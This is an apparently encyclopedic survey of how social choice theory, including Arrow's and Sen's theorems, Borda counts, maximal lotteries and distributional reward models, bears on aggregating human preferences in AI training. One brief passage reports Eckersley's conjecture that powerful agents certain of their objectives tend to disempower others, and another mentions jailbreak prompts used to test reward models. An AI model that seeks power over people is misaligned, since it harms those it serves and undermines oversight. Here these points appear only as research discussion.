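Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, so majority voting gives the group no consistent ranking, though it meets Arrow's other four conditions.

Declaring a tie whenever people disagree doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking. Suppose Ann ranks the answers A, B, C, while Ben and Cara both rank them C, A, B. Everyone prefers A to B, so A must rank above B. But people disagree about how C compares with A and with B, so C ties with both, which means A and B should tie too.

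### Why one person ends up deciding

A set of people controls A over B if the group ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in the set prefers A and everyone else prefers B. The unanimity condition gives the whole population control of every pair. The proof then shows that smaller and smaller sets have control.

Suppose Ann and Cara together control A over B. With the rankings in the table, the group must then place A above B. If it also places A above C, it sides with Ann against both of the others. By independence, it will do so whenever the three divide this way over A and C, so Ann alone controls A over C. If it doesn't place A above C, then C ranks at least as high as A, and therefore above B. Only Cara prefers C to B, so she alone controls C over B. Either way, one person controls a pair.

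A person who controls one pair controls every pair. Suppose Ann controls A over C and ranks the answers A, C, B, while everyone else puts C first and orders A and B however they like. The group places A above C because Ann controls that pair, and C above B because everyone agrees, so it places A above B. This argument doesn't depend on how the others rank A and B, so by independence the group places A above B whenever Ann does. Similar steps cover every other pair, which makes Ann a dictator. In a larger population, subgroups take the places of Ann, Ben and Cara, and repeating the argument shrinks the controlling set to one person.

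With only two answers, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar impossibility theorem holds when the method only has to pick a winner, not produce a full ranking.

### Raters as voters

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to preference training, with raters as the voters and sequences of prompts and answers as the alternatives. He concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating every rater equally. He adds that Arrow's ban on dictators is a weak requirement, since a rule that gives all the power to two raters would satisfy it.

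Developers can still use a rule that breaks one of Arrow's conditions, but different rules may give different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Each of the three answers wins under a different well-known voting rule. The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the pairwise majority results, which form a cycle here, and drops the one with the narrowest margin, so B wins.

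Two companies whose raters have identical preferences could therefore train different models, and an auditor who doesn't know their voting rules could not explain the difference. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules in the model card, a document that describes a model to its users. He thinks it would be simplest for all developers to agree on one rule, but acknowledges that it isn't obvious how they would choose it.

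### Sen's theorem on individual rights

Amartya Sen proved a related theorem in 1970. No rule can meet Arrow's requirements of accepting any preferences and respecting unanimity while also giving at least two people each the right to decide some personal matter. In Sen's example, a prude and a lewd man consider who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants nobody to read it.

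If each man may decide whether he reads the book, "nobody reads it" ranks above "the prude reads it", because the prude would rather not read it, and "the lewd man reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it", because the lewd man would rather read it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so each of the three outcomes ranks below another.

Mishra adapts the example to two raters judging three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. His rankings don't produce the paradox. The raters' rights put "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" third, and their only shared preference, for "complicated" over "fascist", agrees with that order. A conflict would arise if the second rater ranked "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" third, because both raters would then prefer "fascist"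 to "not fascist".

Mishra concludes from Sen's theorem that preference training can't respect every user's private preferences, that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and that developers should build models aligned with particular groups for particular purposes. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, that no rule can guarantee both rights and unanimity for all possible preferences. The conflict in the example arises because each man cares about what the other reads. When people care only about their own affairs, a rule can respect both everyone's rights and unanimity. Sen's theorem doesn't use independence, so a developer who avoids Arrow's theorem by dropping that condition is still subject to Sen's.

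### Comparing whole populations

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley considers Arrow's theorem less of a threat to AI than theorems in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. He thinks some of Arrow's constraints, such as the inability to compare one person's preferences with another's, may not apply to AI systems. He also counts incentive compatibility, the requirement that people do best by reporting their preferences honestly, among those constraints, but it belongs to a separate theorem about strategic voting.

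The theorems of the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius don't depend on people disagreeing. One of them uses four conditions. In a numerical example that illustrates them, population P consists of a million people, each with a welfare of 100, and lives with a welfare of 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living.

1. Raising everyone in P to 101 and adding many people with a welfare of 1 doesn't make things worse. Call the result Q.
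2. If enough people were added, an equal population of the same size as Q, with everyone at 2, is at least as good as Q. Call it R.
3. A population of the same size with everyone at 3 is better than R. Call it S.
4. Some population with very high welfare, which we can take to be P, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, including S.

The first three steps imply that S is better than P, and the last implies that P is at least as good as S, so no consistent ranking satisfies all four conditions.

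Eckersley argues that learning an objective from human feedback doesn't remove such conflicts, because people's pairwise choices reflect the same conflicting principles. Fixing an exchange rate between total and average welfare doesn't remove them either, since a rate that seems sensible for today's population may let the total outweigh the average in a much larger one. He also considers it irresponsible to accept one of the unpalatable conclusions while there is so little agreement about which one to accept.

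He proposes instead that the system should hold explicit uncertainty about its objective. One version lets the system leave some comparisons undecided. In the example it would have to leave at least two of the four undecided, because accepting three would settle the fourth by consistency. Another version gives a probability to each possible ranking. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 25 per cent or more. For a cycle of n steps, the bound is 1/n.

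The system could then act only when one option is more likely to be best than the next by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. Eckersley admits that no way of acting when options can't be compared is ideal. The choice of decision rule matters because a system that averaged over its uncertainty to give each option a single score would have a complete ranking again.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended objectives they are certain about will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents uncertain about their objectives will do so only to those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers parallels with totalitarian politics but no proof. Yampolskiy cites Eckersley's paper in arguing that AI can't be controlled, but its theorems would apply equally to a perfectly obedient machine whose owner had to decide what to ask for.

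### How much Arrow's theorem demands

Arrow's theorem requires a voting rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but the conflict may arise in only a few. Three people can rank three answers in 216 combinations, and majority voting produces a cycle in 12 of them, or about 6 per cent. For very large groups with random rankings, the figure is close to 9 per cent. Real opinions aren't random, so the actual rate could be much higher or lower. A company could use majority voting with a second rule for cycles, but this would violate independence in those cases.

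Allowing a small failure rate does not help with every condition. Elchanan Mossel proved in 2012 that, for random rankings, a rule that satisfies independence and unanimity and is very rarely inconsistent must be nearly a dictatorship. More computing power or more voters don't help either. Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so a developer who collects another kind of information is working on a different problem.

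### Scores that people share

One such kind of information is how strongly people feel. Suppose Ann scores A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, Ben scores them 0, 10 and 3, and Cara scores them 8, 0 and 10. Each person's scores match their ranking in the cycle. The totals are 18 for A, 19 for B and 13 for C, so B comes first.

The totals are meaningful only if a point from Ann counts as much as a point from Cara. Doubling Cara's scores changes none of her choices, as explained in the section on inferring values, but it changes the totals to 26, 19 and 23, so A wins and B comes last. No record of choices can establish the right scale. Giving everyone the same range from 0 to 10 relies on an assumption about fairness, and it makes each score depend on which other answers are available, because the best and worst answers set the ends of the range.

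People can also exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three raters honestly score a response 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first rater reports 0, the average falls to 4, closer to what that rater wants.

Averaging people's values can also give a minority less influence than its share of the population. The Moral Machine project collected answers from the public to dilemmas about self-driving cars, and other researchers proposed fitting a simple scoring model to each person and averaging the models. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* examines the fairness of this method for a population of two groups. Suppose 60 per cent of people share one set of weights and 40 per cent share another, equal in length but at 90 degrees to the first. If the cases on which the groups disagree are spread evenly over all directions, the averaged model agrees with the minority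 in about 37 per cent of them. At 150 degrees, where the groups disagree far more often, it agrees with the minority in about a quarter.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids the problem that different people's reward functions may be on different scales. All possible policies form a solid, as described in the section on proxies, and a person's preferences divide it into better and worse regions. The method uses the volumes of these regions, which stay the same when someone doubles their rewards but change when policies become available or unavailable. It therefore also gains comparability by giving up independence.

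### Limiting the disagreements

Majority cycles can't occur if the answers lie along a line and everyone likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite. For example, people might disagree only about how cautious an assistant should be with medical questions. In that case, the level the median person prefers beats every other level in a majority vote. The rankings of Ann, Ben and Cara can't fit this pattern, because the middle of three answers on a line can never be anyone's last choice, and each of their three answers is someone's last choice.

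The median also resists exaggeration. In the example with ratings of 3, 6 and 6, the median stays at 6 when the first rater reports 0. Conitzer and colleagues point out that nobody can gain by misreporting if their only goal is to bring the median closer to their own rating. But few disputes about an assistant's behaviour concern a single scale. People who disagree about caution may also disagree about politeness or politics, and majority cycles can then return.

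### Several answers instead of one

A language model can already give different answers to the same question. It could give each of the three answers in the cycle a third of the time, which treats Ann, Ben and Cara equally. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that on a controversial subject this might be fairer than always repeating one answer that leaves out part of the debate. But a person may get an answer that almost nobody else would have chosen, and two people with the same question may get different treatment.

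A rule can also choose several winners, which the assistant can present together as typical answers. That works for explanations but not when the system must take a single action, such as braking a car.

Developers can also build separate models for different groups of people. They can build one for each country, or collect feedback first and then group people who agree. Each group still has to settle its internal disagreements, and the split may deepen divisions between groups. Conitzer and colleagues note that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that several AI systems with different goals may come into conflict.

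### Why independence is usually the condition to go

According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of work since Arrow is that combining rankings without a dictator requires weakening independence. Relaxing consistency a little tends to create an oligarchy, a small group that decides whenever its members agree, or to give some people a veto. Few developers would want to give up unanimity, and nobody can prevent raters from having unusual opinions.

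Independence also forces a rule to ignore evidence of how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If one person ranks A above B with ten answers between them, and another ranks A just above B, their lists suggest that the first cares more about the difference, yet the rule must treat the two lists alike when comparing A and B. Most familiar voting rules don't meet this condition, so dropping it allows many established methods.

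The drawback is that adding or removing an option can reverse a decision. In the example with 23 voters, the Borda count places C above B, but if A is withdrawn, B beats C by 13 votes to 10. The most troublesome additions are clones, options that are almost identical. Suppose 52 per cent of diners prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48 per cent an Indian one. If the two floors of the Chinese restaurant are listed separately and its supporters divide equally, the Indian restaurant wins with the most first choices. Candidate answers from a chatbot are often near-copies of one another, so Conitzer and colleagues consider resistance to clones especially relevant to AI. The Borda count lacks this resistance, and standard preference training implicitly uses the Borda count, as the next section explains.

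Dropping independence doesn't stop people from voting strategically. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under every reasonable voting rule, people can sometimes benefit from misreporting their preferences.

### Choosing a rule and justifying it

Conitzer and colleagues see these trade-offs as a reason to use social choice theory in design. Developers already combine feedback from many people, often without deciding how, and the theory gives them rules with known properties. In one proposal, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and an explicit rule combines the rankings before a reward model is trained. In another, developers train a model to predict each person's ratings from their characteristics, simulate a representative population, and combine the predicted ratings. The simulated population could also vote on candidate answers each time a user asks a question.

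Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, object that combining people's views can't replace moral reasoning, because someone still has to decide who counts, how to measure their views and which rule to use. They also warn that hiding these decisions inside a trained model makes them harder to challenge. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar point about how to define the society whose views an AI system should follow.

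The choice of rule matters when a moderation system has to decide whether to remove the well-known photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Removing it protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it serves public access and historical memory but raises concerns about dignity. Given the same moral judgements, a rule that requires two considerations in favour of an action permits only keeping the photograph, while a rule that excludes any action with a consideration against it permits neither option.

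This disagreement is narrower than it appears. Conitzer and colleagues also ask who should provide feedback and whether some people's opinions should count for more, and Baum and Slavkovik don't reject aggregation but want developers to state their assumptions and leave them open to revision. Baum and Slavkovik also conclude from Sen's theorem that some decisions should be left to individuals. For example, someone who objects to nudity should be able to block such images on their own phone, whatever a survey of other users finds.

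The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling start from the duty to justify an AI system to the people it affects. In a 2025 paper listed on Keeling's PhilPeople page, they argue that aiming for an assistant that follows intentions, or is helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. The alternative, described in an Oxford Talks abstract, is to align AI with principles that result from fair processes. People who disagree about morality might accept the same principle for different reasons, or accept a decision because they had a fair say in it.

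One candidate for a fair process is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that participants in an experiment were more likely to choose an AI that helped the most disadvantaged when they reasoned this way. A veil can bring people's rankings closer together, which makes cycles less likely, but people who still disagree behind it need a voting rule, and they may disagree about that too. According to a summary by the research group MINT (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that the current methods of crowdsourced judgements, preference training and written constitutions all fail to make an AI system's morally controversial answers legitimate where reasonable people disagree.

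### Whether AI changes the problem

Arrow's theorem applies to parliaments, hiring committees and families choosing a holiday as much as to AI systems. These groups make decisions every day using rules that break at least one of his conditions. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that AI can't be aligned with many people, just as it doesn't prove that they can't be governed.

Arrow's theorem also applies to a single person who judges by several standards. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating ethical principles as the voters, so that honesty, kindness and caution each give a ranking of the possible answers. If these three rankings match those of Ann, Ben and Cara, a developer who consults nobody else still faces the same cycle.

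But AI does change which of Arrow's conditions are practical to relax. An assistant can easily give each user a different style of answer, which removes much of the conflict over personal matters, whereas a country can have only one speed limit on a given road. A parliament votes on a short list of proposals, but an assistant's possible answers are too numerous to list, so the developer's choice of which ones to show raters can affect the result if the voting rule doesn't satisfy independence. Voters usually know how their ballots are counted, but Mishra noted in 2023 that developers such as OpenAI did not report their voting rules, so users and raters could not contest them.

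## What preference training does when people disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference training, which fits one reward model to many people's comparisons, ranks answers by Borda count.

### From comparisons to a Borda count

The standard method assumes the Bradley–Terry model from the section on inferring values. If u(a) is the score of answer a, the probability that a rater prefers a to another answer b is

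P(a, b) = e^(u(a)) / (e^(u(a)) + e^(u(b))).

Developers look for the scores that make the choices in their data most likely.

The model suits raters who agree on which answers are better and sometimes slip. If raters disagree, there may be no scores that match all their votes, so the developer gets a compromise. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who actually prefer a to b. At the best fit, every answer a satisfies

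Σ p(a, b) = Σ P(a, b),

where both sums run over all the other answers b. If the left side were larger, raising u(a) a little would fit the data better. The right side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the scores put the answers in the same order as the left side. The left side is the Borda count up to a constant factor, because an answer's Borda points from one voter equal the number of answers that it beats in that voter's ranking.

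The proof assumes unlimited data, a dataset that contains every pair of answers equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third.

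| Colour | Votes against red | Votes against green | Votes against blue | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Blue beats each rival by three votes to two, but red has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to green. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores put red 0.31 points above blue, which implies that 58 per cent of people would choose red over blue, but only 40 per cent do. Without the comparisons involving green, blue would have come first.

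People can also exploit the Borda count. If two of the three who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red, red falls to 5 points and blue wins with 6.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues find the choice of red counterintuitive and argue that a model should return the majority's favourite. But red is everyone's first or second choice, while two people rank blue last. Suppose the blue supporters score blue 10, red 9 and green 0, and the red supporters score red 10, green 5 and blue 0. Red then totals 47 and blue 30. If the blue supporters instead give red only 1, red's total falls to 23 and blue is the better choice. The rankings are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which colour is better for the group.

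### When a minority cares more

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons of its answers makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money.

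Suppose 80 per cent of the students have high incomes and lose 1 point of value when the assistant mentions the grant, while the rest gain 20. Mentioning it raises the average value by 3.2 points, but four out of five students vote against it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count usually gives extreme preferences less weight than an average of people's values would. They don't think this is always bad, since an assistant that catered to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the two methods rank answers in the same order if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. The Pell Grant example breaks this assumption because people differ far more about the grant than about other content.

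Researchers measure the harm from ignoring strength of preference by a method's distortion. This is the total welfare of the best outcome divided by the total welfare of the outcome the method selects, in the worst case over people's possible preferences. In the example, if the 1 point counts as a benefit to high-income students when the assistant leaves out the grant, leaving it out is worth 0.8 points on average and mentioning it is worth 4, a ratio of 5. If low-income students gained 200 points from the information, the votes would be the same but the ratio would be 50.

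Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang applied distortion to preference training in 2025. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe that work as measuring how far an alignment method can fall short of the best total welfare. They also cite Shirali and colleagues (2025), who found that pooled training differs from averaging individuals' choice probabilities by a term that depends on how widely preferences vary.

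If one person values answer A 4 points above answer B, and two people value B 1 point above A, then under the Bradley–Terry model they choose A with probabilities of 98, 27 and 27 per cent, which average 51 per cent. Averaging their values first gives A a lead of 0.67 points, and a person who preferred A by that much would choose it 66 per cent of the time. The two calculations would agree if all three people had the same preference.

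### When everyone prefers the answer that scores lower

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, because an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets more points. But a reward model is guaranteed to do the same only if it can score each answer independently. In practice, it computes scores from features of an answer so that it can also score answers nobody has rated.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, and call the theory linear social choice. They require that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher. They also require the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and a weighted sum can produce it. They prove that fitting the weights by minimising a convex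 loss, as the Bradley–Terry method does, can violate both requirements. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out an incorrect value in the published proof, but say that correcting it preserves the result.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how the failure arises with just one rater and three answers. Suppose the rater gives two features weights of 0.5 and 1.

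| Answer | Features | Value to the rater | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The fitted scores come from a reward model whose weight vector must have length 1. The best-fitting weights are about 0.998 and 0.055, which rank B above C even though the only rater prefers C. A differs greatly from both other answers in the first feature, so the fit puts almost all the weight there. B and C are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss. When several raters disagree, the weights stay small without an imposed limit, because a large gap between two scores increases the loss whenever some raters prefer the lower-scoring answer.

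Hollender and Kraiczy focus mainly on training based on a few written principles, with each principle acting as a voter. If this training violates unanimity, an answer could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still score higher. They note that a large group of raters rarely agrees unanimously, so the requirement matters more for a handful of principles.

A more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem on its own. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both requirements can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that unanimity can fail for small neural networks of any fixed width. Their counterexample for polynomials uses 8 answers at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10. If the comparisons are balanced, a model flexible enough to score each answer in its data independently would satisfy unanimity, but this would not guarantee sensible scores for new answers.

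### Changing the rule, the data or the scores

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both requirements. It uses each answer's Copeland score, the number of other answers it beats in a majority vote. In the colour example, blue scores 2, red 1 and green 0. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some weighted sum could put there while respecting every unanimous preference and the places already filled, and it picks the one with the highest Copeland score.

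This rule requires the majority's choice for every pair and a list of which pairs are unanimous, so developers would have to estimate both from samples. It also assumes that a weighted sum of the features can describe each person's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule produces nothing if no weighted sum matches all the unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues present their work as a way to compare methods and don't claim that their rule would train better models.

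Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss but change the data. Comparisons between very different answers, or in directions that appear often, have more influence on the fit. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the two answers in each pair are always the same distance apart, a reward model that scores answers with weighted sums respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, even for answers outside the data. The model can still go against a consistent majority, and real answers don't come in evenly spaced pairs.

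Nasipuri and colleagues allow small corrections to the scores of individual answers. Suppose three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. No weight on that feature can rank the middle answer first. With a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for the middle answer, the scores are 0, 2.001 and 2. Their method finds weights and corrections that respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as it can keep without a cycle. A new answer has no correction and is scored by the weights alone, so the method also penalises pairs that the weights alone get wrong.

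One experiment used 500 votes, in each of which five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. Each statement was turned into 768 features, and the experiment measured how many of the group's preferences the weights reversed.

| Method | All preferences reversed | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |
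| Smallest total correction | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Correction plus penalty for wrong pairs | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The improvement is large, but the count covers the same preferences the methods were fitted to. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, it is easier to fit those preferences closely than to score new statements well. The Bradley–Terry model is also fitted to predict how many people prefer each statement, so its fit depends on the size of each majority, which doesn't affect this count.

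### Answering by lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single best answer with a maximal lottery, an idea from social choice theory that predates language models. A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities beats it on average in majority votes. If one answer wins a majority vote against every other answer, it gets a probability of 1, so the lottery always returns blue in the colour example.

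When majorities form a cycle, the maximal lottery spreads probability over several answers. For Ann, Ben and Cara in the previous section, each answer gets a third. In the example with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7, so the lottery gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Always answering A wins by 1 vote when the lottery picks B (7/11 of the time) and loses by 7 when it picks C (1/11 of the time), so it breaks even on average. Always answering B or always answering C also breaks even.

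Adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the total probability that a maximal lottery gives to the answer and its copies, so maximal lotteries resist clones, unlike the Borda count. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also prove that Nash learning from human feedback, a method from 2023, approximates a maximal lottery. It trains a model to give answers that people prefer to those of a competing model, so it doesn't need one score per answer. They report that in controlled experiments this approach followed majorities and handled cycles better than standard preference training.

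A maximal lottery, like any random choice of answer, can treat people unequally. It also uses only vote counts, so it would leave out the Pell Grant every time.

### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, uses the same comparisons but has the reward model predict a probability distribution over scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers train the model so that random draws from two answers' distributions reproduce the observed choices. A wide distribution is a sign that something outside the data, such as the rater's identity, may be affecting the choices.

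The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by how helpful and honest the answers were and the other half by how harmless they were, but the reward model didn't receive this information. The researchers then counted how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They also counted how often it agreed with raters about which of two answers was more helpful.

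| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, ordinary score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of an answer's score distribution, so an answer scores well only if it does well under nearly every standard in the data. The improvement comes from this caution, because the distributional model did worse than the standard one when it used its ordinary score. A second version of the method reduced the rate less, from 30.5 to 20.3 per cent. These figures measure the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them.

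The method also detected when the helpfulness and harmlessness data were mixed. The answers themselves explained 63 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 53 per cent for the harmlessness data, but 41 per cent when the two were combined. It is less certain how much the widths of the score distributions mean, because the variance-aware reward model in the section on inferring values needed extra judgements to determine its spreads.

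### Rules that discourage strategic voting

Wojtowicz and colleagues look for strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. They assume that each person's welfare is a sum over all the choices an assistant makes between two answers, and that a weighted sum of features describes each person's values. One solution is to vote on each choice separately, using a rule under which an extra vote for an answer never lowers its probability. Voting against your own preference then can't improve that choice for you, and it doesn't affect the others. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people can have any preferences over the outcomes, while the assumptions here restrict those preferences.

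A random dictatorship picks one person at random for each choice and does what that person would do. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled preference training has the same average effect as following a randomly chosen rater, if the assistant faces the same mix of questions as in training. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for raters who always choose the answer they prefer.

This does not contradict the colour example, in which two people gained by lying, because Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. A blue supporter who pretends to prefer green to red loses out whenever the model chooses between those two. If the developer instead trains the assistant to give only the highest-scoring answer, it never chooses between red and green, and people can gain by lying.

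Strategyproof rules can also lose a lot of welfare. Suppose 99 people each prefer one answer by 1 point and one person prefers the other by 10,000. A random dictatorship gives the majority's answer 99 per cent of the time, so it produces less total welfare on average than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every random dictatorship has unbounded distortion, but they found no such extreme cases in four datasets on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models, where the random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare.

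In the language model data, which covered 2,387 people, pooled training, the random dictatorship and even the rule that maximised total welfare each left some people worse off than random choices would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also tested rules that keep everyone's welfare above a chosen floor by giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. Raising the floor lowered average welfare, mostly because of a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

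### Limits that a better method cannot remove

Arrow's theorem covers every rule that meets his conditions, but most of the failures in this section are specific to particular methods, and developers can avoid them by changing the method. The convex-loss theorem doesn't apply to the Copeland-based rule, which gives up Arrow's independence condition. Maximal lotteries avoid Arrow's theorem by producing probabilities instead of a ranking.

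Ge and colleagues also prove more broadly that if the reward model must be a weighted sum of features, any rule that uses only the majority's choice in each pair will sometimes violate unanimity. Their own rule avoids this by also using information about which pairs everyone agrees on.

Some harm arises because comparisons record which answer people prefer but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method can always rank answers by their average value to people. In the Pell Grant example, suppose low-income students gain 2 points from the information instead of 20. Every student votes as before, but mentioning the grant now lowers the average value to students by 0.4 points instead of raising it by 3.2. A method that uses only the votes must rank the answers the same way in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

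This theorem assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer and that the data don't record who made each choice. Developers could collect more information by tracking each person's choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each participant. The model treats more consistent choices as a sign of stronger preferences. Adding up the results assumes that two people who choose equally consistently care equally much, which brings back the previous section's problem of finding a common scale.

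## How much communication it takes to agree on many values

Asking people what they want takes their time, and the total grows with the number of people and questions. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much of that time is unavoidable. In Nayebi's model, people and AI systems exchange messages until their judgements are close enough to count as aligned.

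### The agreement model

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two honest, perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". Their estimates must be equal once they are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Suppose a doctor thinks a medical answer is 70 per cent likely to be safe, while a pharmacist who knows about a drug interaction says 20 per cent. The doctor infers that the pharmacist knows something she doesn't and lowers her estimate. The pharmacist learns something from how far the doctor lowers it, and they keep exchanging estimates until they agree.

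Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two such people can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging a number of bits proportional to 1/ε², however much each of them knows.

Aumann and Aaronson both assume that people start with the same probabilities, called a common prior. Nayebi drops this assumption and allows any number of agents, which may be people or AI systems, and any number of objectives. Each objective f gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1.

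| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| M | Number of objectives | 5: helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy |
| N | Number of agents | 21: 20 raters and one assistant |
| D | Number of states that an objective can tell apart | All combinations of a prompt and an answer |
| ε | Largest acceptable gap between two agents' estimates | 0.1 |
| δ | Acceptable probability of a larger gap | 0.05 |
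| ν | Distance between two agents' priors, added up over all states | 0.4, for priors of 90/10 and 70/30 over two states |

No agent knows the true state. Each has private knowledge that narrows it down to a set of possibilities, and messages help rule more of them out. The agents have reached agreement when, for every objective f and every pair of agents i and k,

Pr(|Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

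where Eᵢ[f] is the score that agent i expects, given everything it has learned.

### The lower bound

Nayebi's main theorem states that no method can guarantee agreement in every case with fewer than about

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, up to a constant factor. The agents in the theorem have unlimited computing power, so faster computers don't help.

The proof in *Computational Complexity of Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a case where each agent privately knows one number and the objective depends on the sum. Each bit can halve the uncertainty about another agent's number, so two agents need about log₂(1/ε) bits to get within ε. The proof adds up these bits over all pairs of agents and all M objectives.

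The table applies the formula to two invented projects, with a tolerance of 0.1 and the unknown constant set to 1. The last row assumes that each agent supplies an equal share of the bits by answering yes-or-no questions, taking five seconds per answer.

| | Small project | Large project |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 3 | 1,000 |
| Agents | 4 | 10,000 |
| Total communication | 160 bits | 330 billion bits |
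| Time per agent | 3 minutes | 23 working years |

Accepting less precise agreement does little to reduce the communication needed, because the amount depends on the logarithm of the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 only triples the communication.

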